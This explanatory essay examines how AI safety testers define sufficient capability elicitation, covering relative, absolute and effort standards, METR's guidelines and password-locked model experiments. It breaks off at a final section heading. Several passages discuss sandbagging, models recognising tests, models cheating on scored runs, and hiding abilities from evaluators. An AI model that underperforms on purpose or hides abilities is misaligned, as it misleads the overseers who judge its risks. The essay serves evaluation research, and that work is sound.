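# Defining maximal capability elicitation for AI models: a fraction of the maximum or an absolute level

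## What it means to get the most out of a model

Capability elicitation means bringing out abilities that a trained AI model does not show by default. People do this by rewording prompts, connecting tools, training the model a little further, or letting it use more computation on each task. Elicitation matters most in safety testing. Companies and government institutes look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and they base decisions about release and security on what they find. A careless test can miss an ability that a patient user later discovers, so testers try to get the best performance they can from each model.

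A model's maximum is the best performance it could reach on a task under stated conditions. Testers usually cannot observe this maximum, only the performance their own efforts produced. The difference between the two is called the elicitation gap. Rules for testers define getting the most out of a model in different ways, and some leave it undefined. Some rules require a test to bring out a fixed share of the maximum, others require a verdict on whether the model can reach a stated level, and many only prescribe an amount of work. The choice determines what a test can establish, above all whether a low score is enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

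### One model, many scores

Changing only the wording of a prompt can change a model's score. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested word prediction, the task language models are trained on. They gave a model a passage without its last word and measured the probability it assigned to the correct word. They also did this with a question before the passage ("What word is most likely to come next in the following text?"), which required the model to interpret the question as well as predict the word. Across this and three other kinds of task, the more demanding format produced lower scores, and the drop was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training.

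Tools have a more obvious effect. A model that makes mistakes multiplying two ten-digit numbers in text can get the exact product by writing and running one line of Python.

A scaffold, which people who run benchmarks often call a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s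 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the model still scored 96.7% with the second harness when reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had reported a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With those settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

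Allowing several attempts also raises a score if testers count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison relayed OpenAI's own figure of 99.2% for Astra "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance on each one solves a task within four about 94% of the time, and a single-attempt rate as low as 70% could produce a four-attempt score of 99.2%. Extra attempts, like longer reasoning, draw on the inference budget, which is the computation a model may use on a task. This budget is usually counted in attempts or in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

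Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, changes the model itself. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, gives the example of making a model highly polite with a small number of carefully chosen examples. The survey also notes that safety fine-tuning often works by suppressing abilities, so a benchmark misses abilities that the model still has. Testers who want to avoid this use a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

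Together these effects are large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how testers elicited them is a claim about a testing configuration. The audit cites work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps).

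### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Looking for a model's best presupposes a distinction between ability and inclination. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it informally: capabilities are what a subject can do, propensities what it tends to do. The difference also has a mathematical form, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. In a standard model from the theory of testing, the chance of success on a task is

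P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success. P rises with θ throughout, so more ability never hurts. For a propensity, such as caution about risk, the researchers multiply two such curves, one rising from a lower limit and one falling towards an upper limit. The result is a hill. Offer a subject $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a reckless chooser and a timid one will miss it.

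A maximum therefore makes sense for a capability but not for a propensity, where success lies within a range and going beyond it in either direction makes things worse. Propensities can still interfere with capability tests. A model that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks may assign them badly because of a bias about age or gender. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues attribute such a failure to the propensity, since the same model can find the best allocation when the bias doesn't apply. Refusal and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, can interfere in the same way.

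Work psychologists met the same problem in people long before anyone tested language models. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces it to Lee Cronbach, who separated tests of what a person can do from tests of what the person does. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the idea to jobs in 1988. On their account, people show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, have been told to do their best, and are evaluated briefly enough to stay focused. Typical performance is what they show over a longer period without such knowledge or instructions. The three psychologists regarded typical and maximum performance as ends of a continuum.

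Klehe and Latham tested the distinction between typical and maximum performance on 167 business students at a Canadian university, whose peers rated their teamwork both under ordinary conditions and during a five-day period of maximum effort. Measures of ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance, as one would expect if everyone was trying hard and motivation therefore varied less. Typical performance is also a weak guide to a person's maximum. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of .42 between the two, so each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

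The analogy to employees' typical and maximum performance helps with AI models up to a point. A default prompt tests typical performance, and elicitation tries to create the conditions for maximum performance. But employees who know that a supervisor is watching have strong reasons to try, and testers cannot assume the same of a model. An instruction to try hard is just another part of the model's prompt, and a model that sandbags does worse when it detects a test.

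### Three standards for enough elicitation

Let E be the score obtained through elicitation, M the highest score the model could get on the same test, F a floor score that requires none of the ability being tested, and T the threshold score at which the ability would become dangerous or otherwise matter.

Under a relative standard, elicitation is sufficient when it reaches a fixed fraction f of the maximum:

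E/M ≥ f.

A plain fraction gives credit for points that cost nothing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns about 25%, so a second version subtracts the floor:

(E − F)/(M − F) ≥ f.

When experimenters can measure both the baseline and the maximum, they call this share the performance gap recovered. Research on elicitation often uses the language of fractions. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), for instance, describes different prompting, steering and fine-tuning procedures as exposing different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. The difficulty is that M, the maximum in the denominator, is unknown for an ordinary model. Researchers can know M from the start if they build a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

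An absolute standard replaces the fraction with a decision about whether M is at least T, and elicitation is sufficient when it settles that question. M cannot be smaller than E, so once E reaches T the answer is yes, apart from measurement error. If E stays below T, testers need an upper bound, a level that the model's performance will not exceed under stated conditions, and that bound must also be below T. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* includes this requirement in its definition of a capability evaluation, though establishing such a bound takes an argument as well as a score.

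Many working rules follow neither pattern. Under an effort standard, elicitation is sufficient when testers have spent a stated amount of effort or matched the effort of a stated kind of user. METR (2024), for example, tells evaluators to use the best-performing of several versions of a model or scaffold, but does not say how close this comes to the maximum. AISI ties elicitation to kinds of malicious user, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match nation-states, whose abilities are hard to estimate because the relevant information is secret.

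An effort standard has a practical advantage because testers can check from their own records whether they met it. But to make a claim about risk based on meeting it, they must also assume that nobody relevant to that risk will try harder or more cleverly than they did.

### Two models and one threshold

Suppose a model becomes dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of tasks (T = 50%), and testers demand 95% of the maximum.

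Model A has a maximum score of 52%, and the test elicits 49.4%. That is 95% of the maximum, so the elicitation exactly meets the relative standard. The testers report that the model is below the 50% threshold, but they are wrong, because a user who elicits the full 52% will exceed it.

Model B can score at most 90%, but it scores 55% in the test. That is only 61% of its maximum, so the elicitation clearly fails by the relative standard. The testers still correctly report that the model is above the threshold.

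So a verdict can be wrong despite good elicitation, or correct despite poor elicitation, depending on where the threshold T lies relative to E and M. If E and M are on the same side of T, the elicitation gap doesn't change the verdict, however wide it is. If T lies between them, even a gap of a few points makes the verdict wrong.

Although the verdict on Model B is correct, the same test would give false reassurance if there were a second threshold at 80% for a more serious danger. The test also distorts comparisons, since the two models' measured scores differ by 5.6 points while their maxima differ by 38. Someone who wants to rank models or track progress over time therefore has good reason to care about the fraction of the maximum that a test elicits, or at least to want that fraction to be the same for every model.

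The two standards connect through a short piece of algebra. If testers know that E is at least fM, then dividing both sides by f gives

M ≤ E/f.

A guaranteed fraction f thus turns a measured score E into an upper bound of E/f. The bound rules out the threshold T only if E/f is below T, that is, if E is below fT. With f = 0.95 and T = 50%, the score must be below 47.5%. Model A's score of 49.4% is too high, and gives a bound of 49.4/0.95 = 52%, which happens to be the true maximum. The testers mistakenly compared E directly with T. If they had used the bound, they would have reported that they could not rule the threshold out.

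The 2.5 points between 47.5 and 50 are the safety margin that testers keep between a measured score and a danger threshold to allow for an elicitation gap. If testers are confident of eliciting at least a fraction f of the maximum, the margin below a threshold T is (1 − f)T. With a threshold of 50%, the score must be below 40% if they are confident of only 80% of the maximum, and below about 30% if they are confident of only the 61% that the test achieved on model B.

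With a floor of F = 25%, the condition for ruling out the threshold becomes E < F + f(T − F), or 48.75%, and the margin halves to 1.25 points. A higher score can now rule out the threshold, but the 95% standard is harder to meet. Model A's elicitation recovered 24.4 of the 27 points between floor and maximum, or 90%, so it no longer meets that standard. A reported fraction is therefore incomplete unless testers also state the floor.

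Finding f is harder than doing the algebra, because f must be a guaranteed fraction for the model under test, and nobody can compute that without knowing M. In practice, testers must either carry f over from experiments on models whose maximum they knew or estimate it from how quickly further effort stopped improving the results, and a margin of 2.5 points is only as trustworthy as that inference.

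### Why a fraction depends on the scale

The percentage of tasks solved has a zero and a ceiling, but "95% of the maximum" is more ambiguous for other measures of ability. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Suppose elicitation brings out a horizon of 4 hours from a model whose maximum is 8. In hours, that is 50% of the maximum. But researchers often plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, and there the result looks much closer to the maximum. For each scale, the last column of the table gives the score below which testers could rule out a threshold of 8 hours if they were guaranteed to reach at least 95% of the maximum.

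| Scale | Elicited | Maximum | Fraction | Score needed to rule out 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4 | 8 | 50% | below 7.6 hours |
| Base-2 logarithm of hours | 2 | 3 | 67% | below 7.2 hours |
| Base-2 logarithm of minutes | 7.91 | 8.91 | 89% | below 5.9 hours |

The model is the same in every row. Switching from hours to minutes changes the result on the logarithmic scale because it moves the zero from a one-hour task to a one-minute task. Subtracting a floor removes this dependence on units. With a floor of one hour, the recovered share is 67% whether the logarithm is taken of hours or minutes. On the plain scale of hours it is 43%, so testers must still choose between measuring in hours and measuring in doublings.

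Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI ability is the right scale. Saying that one thing is twice another, or 95% of it, requires a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. Temperature in kelvins has both. Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Test scores are proper ratios of correct answers, but not of ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but hardly "50% better".

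Lewis illustrates the point with two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability is proportional to minutes, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was greater than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. If ability is measured in doublings, the advance was about 1.3 doublings, one advance among many. Lewis finds the first reading implausible but concedes that one cannot tell from the numbers which is correct.

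Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a rival approach in which language models grade the demands of each task against written rubrics, so that researchers can place any model on a common scale without reference to other models or to a particular benchmark. Such scales should make scores easier to compare and performance on new tasks easier to predict, but it isn't clear that they make fractions of a maximum meaningful. Lewis objects to existing capability indices because the size of their steps depends on an assumed curve linking ability to success. A rubric with numbered levels also leaves open whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

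An absolute standard avoids most of this problem because it only requires checking whether a model is above or below a threshold. A horizon of 4 hours is below a threshold of 8 hours whether it is measured in hours, minutes or logarithms. An earlier essay on the same difficulty, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking key milestones directly instead of combining them into one number, and a danger threshold is such a milestone. The choice of scale still matters for the safety margin, as the last column of the table shows. Testers who derive their margin from "95% of the maximum" can get a cut-off of 7.6 or 5.9 hours depending on the scale, so they must be able to defend the one they used.

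### Success and failure as evidence

Showing that a model meets an absolute standard is easier than showing that it falls short, because one clear success, with any method of elicitation, proves that the model can do the task in that set-up, while a failure does not prove that it can't. For example, *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) explicitly asked three models for solutions that do not rely on cause and effect, and the models produced such solutions in 80–87% of cases across 90 trials. The trials were exploratory and not preregistered, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would do this elsewhere, but they are enough to show that the models could do it. However, a prompt can teach a model a skill as well as reveal one it already has. A model that can add may succeed at multiplication once the prompt explains how to multiply by repeated addition, and the success is then due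 to both the model and the explanation.

A model's failure on a task is much weaker evidence about its capability than a success. Hu and Frank point out that children often fail a task because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold all of it in memory, and succeed on a simpler version that tests the same ability. Similarly, *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared what researchers could decode from language models' internal states with what the models put into words, and warns that the gap may be specific to its test conditions, since other prompts or training might have led the models to express the same information. *Foundational Challenges* states more generally that prompting and fine-tuning often reveal new capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one. A score below the threshold shows that the methods testers tried did not reach it. To call that score an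 upper bound, testers must also assume that no other method would score higher.

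## METR's 2024 guidelines on when to stop improving a test

In March 2024 METR published guidelines on how much elicitation a test of dangerous abilities needs, and an example of a full evaluation protocol. The guidelines are mainly for tests of autonomy, which check whether an AI agent (a model in a scaffold that acts over many steps) could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without relying on people. No evaluator can do all the work that users might later put into a model, so METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing that work first. It proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation, read the remaining failures, and judge which of them more work would easily fix.

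### Sorting the failures

Evaluators begin with the best version of the model they can get. They fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They also give it a scaffold that lets it at least reason step by step, run commands on a computer and manage tasks too long for it to process at once. They improve this set-up on a small set of development tasks and keep separate test tasks for the final score, so that they don't tailor the agent to the test.

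Next they sort the failures. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, and it reveals little about the model's underlying ability. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the agent may submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. Examples are faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept and trouble using information from earlier in a long task. METR also recognised "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but some tasks require that checking.

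Evaluators must deal with every spurious failure, including those that first appear in the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the failure by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They make a good-faith attempt to fix real failures on the development tasks, but real failures in the final test count against the model. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks once no spurious failures remain and they have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the five most important types and found new ones emerging. This stopping rule doesn't depend on the score or on how much the last fix raised it.

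METR tried the sorting on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Trained annotators picked the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. Of these mistakes, 78 (51%) were spurious, 68 (45%) were real and 6 were tradeoffs. METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to the point of the mistake, and generated new actions until one avoided it. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

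The trial shows that the choice of permitted treatment matters. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its runs and half of those failures are spurious. Counting every spurious failure as a success raises the score from 40% to 70%. If evaluators instead repair the spurious failures and four in ten of those runs then succeed, the score rises only to 52%. With a danger threshold of 60%, the choice of treatment would determine whether the model crosses it. The best estimate may lie between the two scores, because three of the six runs that still failed after METR's repairs got stuck repeating an action, which the guidelines also list as spurious.

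### Allowing for what the testers missed

Evaluators had to finish by declaring that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they had used was large enough to cover later gains. METR accepted that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators only had to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so. In the companion protocol, METR asked whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance.

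The protocol has evaluators combine the results into a single score, expressed in hours of human work, and raise it to allow for what the model might gain from, say, several months of further elicitation. They compare only this adjusted score with a danger threshold. METR had no general set of thresholds it felt able to defend, but it offered one cautious rule. It thought that if the measured score was below one hour, deploying the model, or even training a successor with up to four times as much effective compute, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

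METR designed the whole evaluation to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. It wrote that if a developer's team cannot elicit much more from a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort. It cautioned that the team might have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress in building agents might later make a difficult improvement easy.

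METR also suggested two optional ways to check the declarations. Another team could try to beat the score, or evaluators could test whether the whole procedure recovered the hidden ability of a password-locked model. METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### A large gain followed by a small one

To roughly estimate how large the safety margin should be, METR measured how much successive improvements added to one model's performance. It used 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, answering difficult questions and a few cybersecurity exercises. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

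METR first tested different models in the same simple scaffold. It started with the GPT-4 base model, before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and then tested two released versions. Success rose from 5% to 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably calculated before rounding. Switching METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the stronger GPT-4 raised success by about as much.

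METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's chat format and added tools for editing files, browsing and vision. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points. The true gain could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points if the two errors were independent, but this range is only a guide because both agents attempted the same tasks, which makes the errors dependent.

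The 8 points measure only what METR's own techniques added, so they don't show that the gains were levelling off just below the maximum. A model with a maximum of 40% and one with a maximum of 80% could both have produced this result. METR expected "substantial headroom" to remain. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface for customers, and it had left out obvious methods such as training the model on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks might also be less like the ones OpenAI had already optimised for, which would leave more room for easy gains. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and a better starting score would have made the 26-point gain from post-training smaller.

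One competent team with limited access made a serious attempt to improve a well-trained GPT-4 and achieved only a small gain. That is still some evidence about what a similar team would achieve, which is what evaluators should judge under the guidelines.

A later, higher score can also show that earlier elicitation fell short of a given fraction of the maximum, though it can never show that the elicitation reached one. If a second team obtains a score E′, the maximum M is at least E′, so

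E/M ≤ E/E′.

If METR's averages are accurate, the simple scaffold brought out at most 79% (30/38) of what GPT-4 could do on these tasks. The experiment sets no lower limit on that fraction.

### Converting gains into training computation

An improvement of 8 points on one set of tasks may be worth more or less than 8 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in a model's original training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

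1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same computation and given the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ needed to train a model that reaches p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers took their data from published papers, so they could often calculate only a minimum for how much training computation an improvement was worth. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion parameters did without them. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size, and the larger version used about 26 times as much (175/6.7). Adding examples to the prompt was therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in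 training computation on this benchmark.

Other data allowed a direct estimate. In one mathematics experiment, a verifier (a model that chooses among candidate solutions) learned from feedback on every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times as much computation had scored 20 points higher, 72% compared with 52%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the 8 points are worth

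200^(8/20) ≈ 8,

or an eightfold increase.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20, the same range that AISI cites. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The benefit varied by task. Access to a set of tools helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but did not significantly improve translation, although one of the tools was a translation system. The researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5. On that estimate, METR's 26-point gain from post-training corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10.

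Computation, unlike ability, has a true zero, but it has other problems as a unit. A high value can mean either that an improvement helped a lot or that extra training would have helped very little. The unit also can't measure scaffolds that let a model do things no bare model can do. Most importantly, it only measures improvements that somebody has already found. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several improvements gives less than the product of their separate gains, but they leave open whether the total has a ceiling. They advise developers to treat measured abilities as a lower bound and to take precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

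### METR's evaluations in 2025 and 2026

METR still works in much the same order. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first elicit a new model's abilities on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the larger test set, with six attempts at each task. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Since 2025 METR has also relied on information from developers. For its evaluation of GPT-5 it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR listed the assurances it had received, including that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify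 this independently and assumed it was true.

In the same report, METR checked in several ways whether the measured time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, was too low. Two other scaffolds, one of them OpenAI's Codex, seemed to do worse than METR's. The model had up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but those beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR concluded that errors of this size would not change its verdict, because even an aggressive projection of six months' further progress stayed below 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR was less certain about sandbagging. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but it thought a model like this could easily recognise a METR test, and it called its evidence weak.

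For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual restrictions, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Even so, METR would not call any of its time-horizon estimates robust, because they depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The 2024 guidelines had attributed overestimates mainly to memorised solutions and faulty tasks.

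### Does "no obvious fix" describe the model or the evaluator?

The guidelines set a standard for effort. Evaluators may stop when they have removed the failures they know how to remove and made an honest attempt at the most important of the others. They judge their work against what another team could quickly achieve, and never estimate what fraction of the maximum they have reached. They apply an absolute standard only afterwards, when they compare the adjusted score with a threshold, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the quality of the adjustment.

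Whether a failure has an obvious fix depends on the evaluator's skill. Less skilled evaluators will class more failures as real, so the model will seem less capable than it is. METR's definition allows for this, since real failures can include those caused by scaffolding that is not sophisticated enough. One of METR's examples is the difficulty of compressing the history of a long task into the amount of text a model can process. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that condenses long conversations. This suggests that a weakness of this kind can lie in the software around a model, though it does not prove that anyone could have solved the problem for GPT-4, because the model and the tasks are different.

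The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar complaint about METR's current tests, calling METR's harness "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them directly. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations on randomly redrawn data, so they performed about equally. With GPT-5, Codex beat a more elaborate METR scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR's adaptations of both tools were rough, and METR thought small changes might make them moderately better. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a specialist could achieve, but it is evidence against the claim that METR was missing a large gain from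 widely available software.

Some of the sorting also requires little expertise. A failure of behaviour is spurious if attentive people without specialist knowledge can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can learn to identify it, and it recurs in the same direction. Outside reviewers can check much of this in the transcripts. These criteria identify failures that are easy to fix, but the guidelines contain no corresponding test for failures that nobody could fix, so evaluators can classify a failure as "real" simply because they ran out of ideas.

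The objection is therefore correct if someone treats "real" as a fact about the model. It is weaker against an effort standard, which already depends on the evaluators' skill. But people who misuse a model can use techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the safety margin has to cover every technique people discover while the model is still worth using.

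## Experiments on models trained to hide a known ability

METR's experiments with GPT-4 could not show how close its best agent came to the maximum, because nobody knew the maximum. Researchers can get round this problem with password-locked models, because they hid the ability themselves. Without the password, such a model performs like a much weaker one. The researchers can measure its score with and without the password, and then see how far a method of elicitation raises the lower score. If F is the locked score, C the score with the password and E the score after elicitation, the performance gap recovered is

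(E − F)/(C − F).

The formula uses C instead of the maximum M because the password restores only the ability that the researchers trained the model to hide. M is at least as high as C and may be higher.

*Password-locked models*, an early post on the idea from Redwood Research, proposed studying such models to test how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying" and to understand how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

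*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it perform the task well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from testers if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they don't know that prompt. This definition excludes abilities a model would have only after further training or with better tools.

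### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters and four kinds of task:

- 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve
- 12,500 mathematics problems
- 3,726 code critiques, in which the model must explain why a program is wrong
- 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge

They reserved 30% of the problems for elicitation and 20% for measuring the result. They mainly used supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. GPT-4 generated these answers for programming and mathematics, and the other two tasks came with reference answers.

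On tasks that required a long written answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

With good demonstrations, scores came close to the password score in programming, mathematics and multiple choice. Critique scores fell well short, however many demonstrations the researchers used. When they trained instead on critiques written by the strong version of the same model, the score came very close to the ceiling. The shortfall was therefore probably due to the locked model being bad at imitating the reference critiques rather than to the lock.

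Fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they scored with the password, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not close the gap. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Given their result, Greenblatt and colleagues thought a low score from such a test justified a weaker conclusion.

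The demonstrations did not have to cover every locked subject. Training on one category of mathematics problem restored performance on the others. When the researchers locked both programming and mathematics in one model, training on either helped with both. Training on one subject usually helped with others even if each had its own password, though the results varied between subjects on MMLU. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were less effective.

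Testers who cannot write good answers but can recognise them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This took 32,000 attempts, while fine-tuning needed only a handful of demonstrations. The procedure recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It recovered nothing from a model whose default output was random. In experiments reported in April 2026, some models trained to resist reinforcement learning still scored low after it.

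### Ordinary locks and more robust ones

Outside testers often lack the access that fine-tuning requires. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with two less intensive methods, prompting and activation steering. Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text (its activations), usually by adding a fixed vector to them. The researchers tested all three methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind whose lock is harder to undo.

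On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the harder lock. This may be because a prompt needs to change only one letter to correct a multiple-choice answer, while a program has to be right throughout. Combining methods seemed to work better than using one alone, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

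A later experiment complicates that ranking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried six methods on Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock:

- Prefill writes the first words of the model's reply for it, committing it to state the correct answer.
- Five-shot prompting puts five solved examples in the prompt.
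- Noise injection adds random noise to the model's weights, in the hope of disrupting the underperformance before the ability.
- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights.
- LoRA fine-tuning trains a small add-on instead.
- The researchers' own method trains only selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method. The instruct models, unlike the base models, have had post-training.

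| Method | Ordinary lock, base | Ordinary lock, instruct | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

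These accuracies alone don't give the share of the gap recovered, which also depends on the password score. But as with METR's two scaffolds, a higher score shows how far a lower one fell short. Full fine-tuning on the ordinarily locked base model brought out at most 49% (28.2/57.8) of what the model could do. A model that scores 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, must still be avoiding correct answers or giving replies that can't be graded.

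Fine-tuning did worse than a few words of prefill on both ordinary locks. This may reflect the amount of training more than the method. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. No method was best on all four models. Against the harder lock, prefill had the highest score on the base model and almost the lowest on the instruct model. Testers therefore can't assign a single recovered fraction to "fine-tuning" or "prompting" in general, because the fraction also depends on the amount of data, the model and the task.

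### A testing team that did not know which models were locked

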